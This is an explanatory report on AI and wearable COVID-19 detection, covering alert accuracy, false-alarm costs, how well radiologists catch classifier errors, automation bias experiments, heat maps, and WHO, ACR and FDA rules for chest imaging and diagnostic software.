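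These savings depend on the accuracy of the alerts, which Quer and colleagues took from their earlier study during the pandemic. They say the model needs new values for later variants and different infection rates, and the policy needs testing in practice. Real alerts can be much less accurate, as COVID-RED shows.

A diagnosis needs much stronger evidence. After an alert in New York, the chance that the wearer had a confirmed case of COVID-19 was 1 in 24. If isolating each person with a confirmed case prevented one infection, isolating everyone with an alert would be worthwhile only if 24 isolations did less harm than one infection. US regulators authorised an armband for COVID-19 screening during the pandemic, but not for diagnosis.

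Not getting an alert doesn't prove that someone is healthy either. NightSignal gave no timely warning to 17 of the 84 infected people, some of whom may not have worn their watches enough. Someone with symptoms should take a test whatever the watch shows.

### What repeated false alerts cost

In New York, testing people after each alert took about 18 tests to find one case of COVID-19, or eight to find one respiratory infection of any kind. This may be acceptable for a home antigen test, but quarantine while waiting for a laboratory result is a much greater burden.

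*Deploying wearable sensors for pandemic mitigation* (Duarte, Arora and colleagues, 2022) estimated these costs for Canada's second wave, from September 2020 to February 2021. Two of its authors had helped develop NightSignal. The model assumed that 4% of the population used an alerting app with 80% sensitivity and 92% specificity, and that half of those alerted took a laboratory test and quarantined for the two days until the result.

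In the model, the app prevented 16% of infections. More than a fifth of that benefit came from quarantining uninfected people, who could not catch the virus while they stayed at home. On any given day, 75,000 to 125,000 users were in quarantine by mistake, an average of about two days a month for each user. Demand for laboratory tests rose by 52%.

Raising the specificity to 98.4% cut mistaken quarantine to less than half a day a month. Offering a rapid test after each alert, and asking only those who tested positive to quarantine, also reduced lost days and the number of laboratory tests. This second approach doesn't require a better algorithm, and it adds a check before anyone is asked to quarantine.

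People also stop responding to alerts. In New York, 23% of alerts did not lead to a test, even though tests were free, participants received $25 for travel, and staff contacted them every day for up to a week if they had not arranged one. A commercial app has no staff to follow up, so its users would probably ignore more alerts.

In the NightSignal study, 73% of survey respondents found the number of red alerts acceptable, and Alavi and colleagues reported no alarm fatigue. But a red alert in that study only coloured a day on a calendar and asked the wearer to fill in a survey. People might be less tolerant if each alert meant missing a shift at work. Wearers who have learned that alerts usually follow wine or a bad night's sleep may also dismiss one that follows an infection.

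### Consumer devices in 2026

Several companies now offer illness-related alerts to the public, but do not present them as COVID-19 tests. Oura's *Symptom Radar*, a help page updated in May 2026, describes a feature of its smart ring that looks for early signs of respiratory illnesses such as colds and influenza. The feature uses temperature, breathing rate, heart rate, heart rate variability and inactive time, and needs at least seven nights of data from the past two weeks. Each morning it shows no, minor or major signs of strain, and recommends rest if there are any. Oura warns that users may feel ill without getting an alert or get one when they feel fine, and that the ring is not a medical device.

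In June, Samsung (2026) announced a similar feature, Vitals, for its next watches. It compares five overnight measurements, including skin temperature and blood oxygen, with the wearer's baseline. Samsung says Vitals notifies users only after a meaningful change, to help them judge whether they need rest or are fighting an illness. The company states in the small print that Vitals is not intended for diagnosing disease.

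Neither the Oura page nor the Samsung announcement gives a sensitivity, a specificity or a PPV, so buyers cannot tell from them how often an alert will be wrong. Topol (2026) says in *The Big Holes in Wearable Heart Rate Variability And Readiness Scores* that well over 100 million American adults use wearables. If 100 million people received a daily prediction with the New York study's error rate, about two million would get a false alert every day.

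Newer algorithms still rely on the ideas behind NightSignal. In *Early Detection of Infectious Diseases Using Wearable Sensor Data*, López-Vizcaíno (2026) analysed 2019 and 2020 Fitbit records from 435 people. Measuring recent changes from each person's healthy baseline worked much better than using the basic sensor data, and the best version reached an F1 score of 0.78, about five and a half days before diagnosis. An optional rule required two abnormal days before an alarm. The study was retrospective, and an F1 score does not show how many false alerts a healthy wearer would get in a month.

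Alerts from wearables have not yet been shown to improve health. The review *Influenza virus research in an era of emerging respiratory threats* found no prospective study in which care guided by wearables improved patients' outcomes, and it describes this kind of monitoring as exploratory.

Data from many people may be more useful for tracking outbreaks than for warning individuals. UKHSA, the UK's public health agency, reports in *AI sleep data could provide one-week early warning of flu and COVID-19* (2026) that coughs recorded by a sleep app could signal outbreaks early. A health agency does not need to know which coughing users are infected. If false signals stay fairly steady, a rise across thousands of users can still reveal an outbreak, although holidays and other shared events could also cause a rise.

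## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

The errors that human review can correct depend largely on how a hospital arranges it. A radiologist may reread the image the software scored, or a doctor may add evidence the software didn't have, such as a history of exposure or an RT-PCR result. Staff may do this for every patient or only for those the software flags.

### Rereading the image or adding new evidence

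In the earlier example with 4.8% prevalence, the X-ray system flagged 412 of 1,000 patients, and 41 of those flagged were infected. Suppose staff swab all 412 using a test with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, whose errors are independent of the software's. About 37 of the 41 infected patients and about 4 of the 371 uninfected ones would test positive, so the PPV would rise from about 10% to about 91%. A sensitivity of 90% is optimistic for a single swab. At 70%, the PPV would still be almost 90%, but the swab would miss 12 infected patients instead of 4.

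Suppose a radiologist rereads the 412 X-rays instead. Kriza and colleagues found that human readers of COVID-19 scans had a median sensitivity of 71% and a median specificity of 85%. At those rates, if the radiologist's errors were independent of the software's, 56 false alarms would remain and the PPV would be 34%.

The radiologist's errors are unlikely to be independent of the software's, because both depend on the same shadows in the image. Either can mistake fluid from heart failure for COVID-19 pneumonia. At worst, the software has flagged every uninfected patient whom the radiologist would misjudge, and 143 false alarms remain after the radiologist's review.

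| Check on the 412 flagged patients | Infected, confirmed | Infected, wrongly cleared | False alarms left | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 0 | 371 | 10% |
| Radiologist rereads, errors overlap fully | 34 | 7 | 143 | 19% |
| Radiologist rereads, errors independent | 29 | 12 | 56 | 34% |
| Swab, errors independent | 37 | 4 | 4 | 91% |

(The PPVs come from unrounded figures.)

Asking a patient about loss of smell or taste can help as much as a second reading. In the Cochrane review of symptoms, this loss multiplied the odds of infection by about five. For a flagged patient, that would raise the chance of infection from 10% to about 36%, again assuming independence. But most infected people in that review had not lost their sense of smell.

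Radiologists struggle with some of the same cases as the software. In *Diagnostic Performance in Differentiating COVID-19 from Other Viral Pneumonias on CT Imaging*, four readers and a classifier assessed CT scans of 220 patients with COVID-19 or another viral pneumonia. The readers were 74% to 78% accurate, depending on how the researchers counted uncertain scans, and the classifier was 79% accurate. Since 151 of the patients had COVID-19, calling every scan positive would have been 69% accurate. The readers agreed well with one another, which suggests that many of their errors came from the images and that a fifth reader would have repeated them.

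Human review works better when the software makes errors that a radiologist would not. *Quantitative Evaluation of COVID-19 Pneumonia CT Using AI Analysis* tested a program with a sensitivity of 80.8% and a specificity of only 50%. A radiologist had the same sensitivity and a clearly higher specificity, so having a radiologist review the program's results could have removed many of the false alarms.

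No reader can find disease that the image does not show. For *Artificial intelligence on COVID-19 pneumonia detection using chest xray images*, Baltazar, Manzanillo and colleagues (2021) collected 135 X-rays from patients with positive swabs at a hospital in the Philippines. They labelled only 77 as COVID-19 pneumonia, and the other 58 were normal or showed some other abnormality. They intended their software to help radiologists decide who needed an RT-PCR swab test to confirm the diagnosis.

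An experiment with professional radiologists supports giving reviewers new evidence. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. One reason the predictions didn't help was that the radiologists treated their own reading and the AI's prediction as statistically independent. In the 412-patient example, a reviewer who made that mistake would believe a twice-flagged patient had a 34% chance of infection when it could be as low as 19%. The radiologists also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, so they made errors in both directions.

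### The patients the software clears

The software misses 7 of the 48 infected patients, and checking the 412 patients it flagged cannot find them. The swab then misses about 4 more, so about 11 infected patients go undetected. Together, the two steps have a sensitivity of about 77%, lower than either step alone.

Swabbing all 1,000 patients would find about 43 infections and raise about 10 false alarms. Using the software first saves 588 swabs and misses six or seven more infections. A hospital running out of swabs might accept the extra misses, but one with plenty has little reason to.

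Doctors can order a swab for a patient the software has cleared if the patient has a fever, known exposure or a low oxygen level. This review can correct false negatives, provided the doctor does not treat the software's result as final.

A hospital that checks only flagged patients also can't measure how many infections the software misses. It could swab a random tenth of the cleared patients, but in this example those 59 people would include fewer than one infected patient on average. Staff would need to combine results from many thousands of patients to get a useful estimate of sensitivity.

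### Radiologists compared with AI

The review by Kriza and colleagues, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also covered studies in which readers had AI help. The table gives the results on the 12 studies' test datasets.

| | Human readers | AI alone | Readers with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, range | 42% to 100% | 60% to 95% | 81% to 98% |
| Sensitivity, median | 71% | 85% | 91% |
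| Specificity, range | 26% to 100% | 61% to 96% | 78% to 99% |
| Specificity, median | 85% | 86.5% | 91% |

Readers with AI have the highest median sensitivity and specificity, but only three studies measured their sensitivity and only two measured their specificity. The columns therefore cover different patients, scans and readers, so the differences between them may have little to do with AI.

The wide ranges for human readers matter more to a hospital planning a review step. In one American study, three experienced chest radiologists read the same 500 X-rays. Their sensitivities were 42%, 68% and 90%, and their specificities were 96%, 85% and 55%, respectively. They seem to have differed mainly in how readily they called an X-ray positive. If they were reviewing flagged patients, how many false alarms they removed and how many infections they wrongly dismissed would depend heavily on who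 was on duty.

The X-ray system that Murphy and colleagues tested in the Netherlands performed about as well as six radiologists. At 75% sensitivity, its positive predictive value was 77%, compared with 72% for the radiologists' consensus, and its negative predictive value was 76%, compared with 78%. At 85% sensitivity, it outperformed each of the six radiologists.

Wehbe and colleagues compared DeepCOVID-XR with the consensus of five radiologists on 300 American X-rays. The software had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 92%, compared with 70% and 89% for the radiologists, and these differences could be due to chance. The software took about 18 minutes, while each radiologist took 2.5 to 3.5 hours. The same classifier found only 7% of the positives in Glasgow, so matching radiologists at the hospitals where it was developed did not guarantee that it would match them elsewhere.

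Kriza and colleagues were cautious about these results. They excluded 8 of 20 eligible studies for a high risk of bias in at least two areas, and the remaining 12 were too different to pool. In several, the patients with and without COVID-19 differed in age or sex. They also warned about shortcuts and about infections that the reference swabs had missed. They concluded that the software was most promising for prioritising patients where COVID-19 was common, and that human readers remained crucial.

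### Radiologists helped by AI

The best-known test of AI assistance among those 12 studies comes from *AI Augmentation of Radiologist Performance in Distinguishing COVID-19 from Pneumonia* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2020). Six radiologists with 10 to 20 years of experience sorted 119 CT scans into COVID-19 and other pneumonia. At least a day later, they read the same scans in a different order, this time with the AI's predictions.

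| | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% | 96% |
| Sensitivity | 79% | 88% | 95% |
| Specificity | 88% | 91% | 96% |

The improvement was statistically significant, but all six radiologists read the scans without AI first, so some of the gain could have come from seeing them a second time. The AI was wrong on only about five of the 119 scans, which is too few to show what the radiologists would do with a less accurate system.

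The AI's accuracy is also doubtful. The COVID-19 patients in its data came mainly from China in 2020 and were 48 years old on average, while the patients with other pneumonias came mainly from the United States between 2017 and 2019 and were 62 on average. Its accuracy fell to 87% on patients from separate hospitals, barely above the radiologists' unaided accuracy on the first set. Even that test paired COVID-19 patients from one Chinese hospital with other patients from an American one, so a classifier could still have scored well by recognising the hospital.

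The study therefore shows that radiologists can benefit from AI predictions that are nearly always right, but it can't show whether they would notice the errors of a system that had learned a shortcut.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should overrule it. Researchers measure it by giving readers wrong answers.

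In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 American clinicians and real cases of acute respiratory failure, a setting close to COVID-19 diagnosis. The clinicians saw each patient's history, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, then decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have more than one of these conditions. The clinicians handled three cases without AI and then six with it, including three chosen because at least one of the AI's predictions was potentially harmful.

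For conditions that the AI usually got wrong, clinicians' treatment accuracy was 62% without AI and 50% with it. The share of patients treated unnecessarily rose from 40% to 55%, and the share left without a needed treatment rose from 31% to 41%. The clinicians did worse with the AI even though they had access to the full case, so giving reviewers more evidence does not guarantee that they will trust it over the AI's answer.

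The drop in accuracy can be much larger. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The AI was fictitious and the ratings didn't affect any patients, so these figures probably don't predict error rates in a clinic.

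Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested how radiologists respond to real mistakes made by a commercial AI product. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. In half the scans, the software had falsely flagged an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Without the software, the three least experienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings of the falsely flagged vessels. With it, they were certain in only 7, and they recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of 9. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the software.

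The software also helped the least experienced readers find real aneurysms, raising their sensitivity from 69% to 100%. Two radiologists in the study said they would feel compelled to follow up a flag even if they doubted it, because of possible legal consequences. Reviewers under similar legal pressure could confirm COVID-19 flags they don't believe.

Reviewers can defer to the AI on treatment even when it doesn't change how they read the image. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested residents in a breast-imaging simulation. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI. Checking only whether reviewers read the images correctly would miss this error.

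Some of this is ordinary deference to advice. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong advice significantly reduced accuracy whichever label it had. Replacing the software's suggestion with a colleague's would therefore not remove the problem.

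Other studies found less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that in a randomised trial of AI-assisted pathology, accuracy fell after AI help in 32 observations, or 0.6%. That percentage includes the observations in which the AI was right, so it can't be compared directly with results from experiments that deliberately supplied wrong answers. The trial still shows that automation bias may cause few errors overall if the AI is seldom wrong, but a COVID-19 system whose flags are 90% false does not meet that condition.

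Reviewers can be more sceptical of software than of colleagues. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared AI with a human as the first of two mammogram readers. When the first reading was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the correct decision were about twice as high if the first reader was the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% versus 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms at its chosen threshold.

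Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists at first rejected 30% of the software's positive findings, but only 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half of the findings and others almost none. Agreement rates alone cannot show whether the radiologists had learned when to trust the software or were checking it less carefully.

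### Why shortcuts and workload defeat a careful reviewer

A shortcut can be impossible to detect from a single X-ray. Radiologists expect to see a side letter, so it gives them no reason to doubt a score, and they may be unable to see a small difference in sharpness. If the patient also has real shadows in the lungs, a reviewer will naturally assume that they caused a high score, even if the classifier was responding to the scanner.

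If the software flagged half of all portable X-rays regardless of infection, a reviewer checking one patient at a time might never notice, because the pattern appears only across many patients. Staff could detect it by using later swab results to compare the share of correct flags from portable and fixed X-ray machines, or from different wards.

Time also limits human review. The radiologists in the DeepCOVID-XR comparison spent about 30 to 42 seconds on each X-ray. At that speed, rereading the 412 flagged images would take about 3.5 to 5 hours, and rereading all 1,000 would take about 8 to 12. A hospital that bought the software to save radiologists' time would lose much of that benefit and would be tempted to shorten the check.

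*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites evidence that automation bias grows as an answer becomes harder to verify. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds with the software, and the radiologists warned that it encouraged complacency. Many worried little about aneurysms the software might miss because they assumed the manufacturer had designed it to be highly sensitive. Faster reading is useful when the software is right, but it left the readers less time to notice errors.

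A low PPV creates the opposite danger, that reviewers will dismiss correct flags. When nine flags in ten are false, a reviewer who dismisses every flag is right 90% of the time but misses all 41 infected patients the software detected. A hospital could identify this problem by recording how often each reviewer overrules the software and the patients' later swab results.

### Heat maps do not reveal wrong answers

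Developers often show a saliency map, or heat map, beside the score so that a reviewer can see whether the score was based on the right part of the image. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether these maps distinguish correct flags from false ones.

They trained two networks on ChestX-ray14, from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, and tested them there, at Stanford in California and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about 12 findings, including pneumonia but not COVID-19. Between 47% and 66% of the flags at each site were false. For every flag, the team calculated how strongly the heat map concentrated on the chest:

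E = (share of the heat map inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

A map spread evenly over the image has an E of 1. If a sensible-looking map indicated a correct answer, true flags would have a higher E than false ones. The table compares how well E and the model's confidence separated true flags from false ones for one network, DenseNet-121. Confidence is the distance between the model's score and the threshold.

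| AUC for separating true flags from false | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map concentrated on the chest | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Model's confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

The heat maps were useless at two sites and somewhat informative in Hanoi, though less so than confidence. Combining maps with confidence did not help. At the NIH, after adjusting for confidence, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, whereas in Hanoi flags with concentrated maps were more likely to be correct. An error detector set up at the NIH using both heat maps and confidence measures therefore performed worse in Hanoi than one using confidence measures alone.

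For this type of network, the full map, summed over the image, is proportional to the score minus a constant, so it only shows where the evidence for the score lies. A reviewer who treats the map as a second opinion is therefore counting the same evidence twice. For example, a real shadow in the lung that has another cause can produce a confident false alarm for pneumonia, and the map will correctly highlight that shadow.

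Chapagai and colleagues did not test how radiologists use the maps, but other researchers have tested heat maps with clinicians. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which clinicians judged the causes of respiratory failure. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. Deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them, but the gap between those two figures could be due to chance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

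Reviewers still have good reason to distrust a result when the saliency map highlights the corner of the image, but they should not trust a result just because the map highlights the lungs.

### Uncertainty scores and withheld answers

A model's confidence score is more useful than a heat map, though its effect is modest. In Hanoi, keeping only the half of DenseNet-121's flags with the highest confidence reduced the share that were false from 57% to 42%. The discarded half would have included some true findings, so a hospital would still need to check those patients another way.

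Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports on mammography software that gives readers this kind of information. It sorts cases into reliable positives, reliable negatives and an uncertain group in which radiologists should rely on their own assessment. According to results presented at the Radiological Society of North America's meeting, which ended on December 3, 2026, average sensitivity was 95% with this software, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. (The article's summary gives 93% instead of 95%.)

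NPV rose from 66.4% without AI to 94.6% with it, but specificity and PPV did not change significantly. The software therefore reduced missed cancers, but there is no clear evidence that it reduced false alarms, which are the larger problem in the COVID-19 example. The low NPV without AI means that the test set contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does, where most women have no cancer and even a poor reader would have a very high NPV. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, called for larger reader studies and tests in varied screening populations.

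An uncertainty score helps only if the software is less confident when it is wrong. The letter-swapping experiment showed that a classifier that relies on a side letter can be extremely confident and wrong.

Another approach is to hide answers that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested it on half of their clinicians, who saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of a withheld prediction. Their accuracy was 55%, compared with 50% for clinicians who saw the wrong predictions and 62% without AI. Unnecessary treatment returned to about its original level, but the share of patients who didn't get a treatment they needed stayed at 42%, compared with 31% without AI.

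The clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it was not one. Missed treatment rose by 13 points among those who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, but the second group was also older and included more physicians. The experiment's conditions were more favorable than a hospital's would be, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, and a hospital's software would have to choose without them.

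The Minnesota system set aside some X-rays without a COVID-19 score. A busy doctor who sees no score might make the same mistake and assume there was nothing to report, so the record should state that the software did not assess the image.

### Reading the image before seeing the AI's answer

A hospital can also hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. The hospital then has an independent first opinion and can measure how often the AI changes it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays before they saw the AI's decision and heat map, and could then change their answer. Correct AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points. Wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students.

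These losses are much smaller than those in the mammogram experiment, perhaps partly because participants committed to an answer first. The two experiments differed in their readers, images and AI errors, so the comparison is only suggestive. Committing first did not eliminate automation bias, since some participants still abandoned correct answers.

A stricter form of review has the AI and a radiologist read each scan separately and sends disagreements to another person. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* cites a trial in which AI replaced the second of two radiologists. Cancer detection held steady, but the number of cases needing arbitration rose by 38%. For COVID-19, a swab test could settle most disagreements, and it would be cheaper than a third reading and provide new evidence.

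### When review makes a strong system worse

Some researchers argue that human review can reduce accuracy when the AI is better than the reviewer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). The combination did better than the human alone when the human was the stronger partner (0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54).

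In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), a model working alone had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.824. Radiologists scored 0.698 alone and 0.743 with the model's help, so letting them make the final decision would have lost much of the model's advantage. The best result, 0.841, came from giving the radiologists' input to the model. In Bai and colleagues' CT study, assisted radiologists were also less accurate than the AI alone, at 90% versus 96%, though differences between hospitals may account for some of the AI's accuracy.

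*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) reanalysed data from 227 radiologists and found that their average accuracy was only 0.52 percentage points higher with AI. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgement correctly, hospitals should usually give each case to either a radiologist or the AI alone.

For COVID-19, this argument applies when the software is more accurate than the reviewer on the hospital's own patients and the reviewer has only the same image. Software can be more accurate than radiologists. In a Hong Kong study that Kriza and colleagues reviewed, software found 85% of infected patients from their X-rays and radiologists found 49%, with almost equal specificity. If those radiologists could have dismissed the software's flags after rereading the images, they could have discarded a large share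 of the correct ones.

But a hospital can't assume it has such a system. Most of the X-ray classifiers tested on outside data had AUCs well below their published results, and some performed close to chance. The hospital would first have to compare the software with its radiologists on its own recent patients, using swab results as the reference standard.

The argument is much weaker when reviewers also use a test more accurate than the software, such as the swab in the 412-patient example.

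## What clinical guidance and regulators require

Early in the pandemic, before most detection software existed, medical bodies prioritized swab tests over chest scans. Their advice covers chest imaging in general and does not mention AI, but software that reads the same images is subject to the same limits.

### When a scan may inform a diagnosis

The World Health Organization (WHO) published *Use of chest imaging in COVID-19* in June 2020. The guide covers X-rays, CT and ultrasound in adults, from arrival at a health facility to discharge. Radiology Business' *World Health Organization urges against using chest imaging to diagnose COVID-19* lists three recommendations on diagnosis. For people without symptoms, WHO suggests not using imaging to diagnose COVID-19. For people with symptoms, it suggests not using imaging if RT-PCR is available and the result comes back in time. Imaging can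 help if RT-PCR is unavailable, if the result is late, or if the first swab is negative but the doctor still strongly suspects COVID-19. Even then, WHO treats the scan as one part of an assessment that also includes symptoms and laboratory results.

The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2020), the professional body for US radiologists, advises against using CT to screen for COVID-19 or as a first-line test. It says a viral test must confirm the diagnosis even when a scan looks typical.

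| Situation | WHO on chest imaging | ACR on CT |
|---|---|---|
| No symptoms | Not for diagnosis | Not for screening |
| Symptoms, prompt RT-PCR available | Not for diagnosis | Not as a first-line test |
| Symptoms, RT-PCR missing or late | May be part of the assessment | Strong caution |
| Symptoms, negative swab, strong suspicion | May be part of the assessment | Only for hospital patients with a specific clinical reason for CT |

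In March 2020 some American practices were using CT to decide whom to swab or admit, much as developers later hoped to use AI. The American College of Radiology (ACR) urged caution because a normal CT does not rule out infection and an abnormal one is not specific to COVID-19. It added that a normal scan should not stop a doctor from quarantining a patient. It also warned that a scanner room might have to stand empty for about an hour after an infected patient, delaying other people's scans.

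The ACR last updated its statement on 22 March 2020, when tests were scarce and influenza was much more common than COVID-19 in the United States. The statement is still on the ACR's website without a withdrawal notice. WHO intended to update its guide regularly, according to RSNA's *WHO Issues Global Guidance for Chest Imaging in COVID-19*, but WHO's website still lists the June 2020 edition. The case for using RT-PCR before imaging has become stronger since 2020, because RT-PCR is faster and recent variants leave more patients with clear lungs.

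Neither document is law. A doctor may depart from either one, although a court might consider them when judging whether the doctor was negligent.

Under this advice, an AI reading of a chest scan carries no more weight than the scan itself. Guy Frija, one of the radiologists behind the WHO guide, named AI as an open research question in the RSNA article. Until researchers answer it, an AI detection is at most a reason to suspect COVID-19, and where RT-PCR results come back promptly, the guidance gives a hospital no reason to use the scan for diagnosis.

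The software is more useful after a negative swab. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having COVID-19, and the first swab is negative. If the swab has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%, the chance falls to about 23%. If the two tests err independently, a flag from the Dutch X-ray system, set to 85% sensitivity, would then raise the chance to about 40%, and a clear result would lower it to about 7%. At 40%, the doctor has good reason to repeat the swab and keep the patient isolated meanwhile, but the patient still probably does not have the disease.

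### An armband that may not diagnose

A regulator can write this kind of restriction into a product's authorisation. On 19 March 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued an emergency use authorisation for the Tiger Tech COVID Plus Monitor, an armband. Such an authorisation allows the use of an unapproved product during a declared emergency if no adequate alternative exists. The FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update* calls the armband the first COVID-19 screening device based on machine learning.

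Two light sensors in the armband record the pulse in the upper left arm for three to five minutes. A model then looks for signs of certain conditions, such as blood that clots too easily, which is common in COVID-19. A green light means the model found no such signs, a red light means it did, and a blue light means the result is inconclusive.

In its authorisation letter, the FDA (2021) allowed only trained staff to use the armband, and only to screen people over five who had no symptoms. Staff had to take each person's temperature first and use the armband only if there was no fever. A school or workplace could then use the armband's light and a decision tree in the instructions to decide whether to let the person in.

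Tiger Tech Solutions' *Package Insert / Instructions for Use* opens with a warning that staff must not use the device to diagnose or exclude infection. It compares a red light to a fever because sepsis, cancer or a severe allergic reaction can also cause a red light. A green light does not rule out the virus.

The reported accuracy was far higher than that of most wearables.

| Study | Infected people with a red light | Uninfected people with a green light |
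|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 68 of 69 (98.6%) | 376 of 398 (94.5%) |
| School | 7 of 7 | 412 of 412 |

These figures still support the ban on diagnosis. If 2% of the people screened were infected, the hospital study's rates would produce about 20 correct red lights and 54 false ones per 1,000 people, a PPV of 27%. The school study detected all seven infected people in its sample, but with so few cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 59%.

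The FDA described the two studies' results as similar, but their false-alarm rates differed by more than chance can explain. At the hospital's rate, about 23 uninfected people at the school would have had a red light, but none did. Hospital patients are more likely to have the other conditions that can trigger the device, so its false-alarm rate probably depends on where staff use it.

The FDA therefore ordered a follow-up study as a condition of the authorisation. Within a year of starting distribution, the company had to report on 100 consecutive people with a red light and 1,000 consecutive people with a green one, all of whom had taken an RT-PCR test the same day. The RT-PCR results for people with a green light would show how many infections the armband missed. At 2% prevalence, a device with 98.6% sensitivity would miss fewer than one infected person per 1,000 green lights, and one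 with 60% sensitivity would miss about nine.

The FDA's letter did not allow the armband's result to serve as a diagnosis, but it also did not require a swab after every red light. It left the next step to local rules, and a school could turn a child away on the armband's result alone, just as it could after a temperature check.

The armband is still listed in FDA's *Other Medical Device EUAs*. However, according to FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19*, the US health secretary decided on 29 June 2026 that the emergency no longer justified these authorisations, and they lapse on 26 December 2026. If the FDA has accepted a manufacturer's ordinary marketing application before that date, it does not intend to object to the manufacturer distributing the device while the application is pending. It is unclear whether Tiger Tech has applied.

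### US rules for software that reads scans

Outside emergencies, the main question in the United States is whether a program counts as a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, a program must meet all four conditions in the statute:

- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system.
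- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the FDA interprets the statute's conditions but, unlike the statute, is not binding. The FDA published this version on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January.

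A COVID-19 classifier analyses X-rays or CT scans, so it is a medical device however carefully a radiologist checks its results. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, gives the example of software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a suggested diagnosis. Such software can avoid FDA enforcement, but it becomes subject to FDA oversight if it also analyses the image to produce the findings.

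The rules for other kinds of COVID-19 detector depend on their users and intended purpose. A program that suggests possible diagnoses to a doctor from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values can qualify for the exemption for software that supports health professionals. A symptom checker for the public cannot, although the FDA chooses not to enforce device rules for some low-risk software. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), an unofficial transcript of the guidance, activity monitors are not medical devices unless their makers intend or market them for a medical purpose. A company can therefore keep a ring or watch outside these rules by presenting its alerts as wellness information, but the device would probably lose that status if the company advertised COVID-19 detection.

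The FDA also describes what a professional needs to review a recommendation. The software or its labelling should state the intended patients and the inputs, and explain in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm. It should describe the data well enough for a doctor to judge whether the patients in it resemble their own. The output should also show what is missing or unusual about the case, such as a corrupted input.

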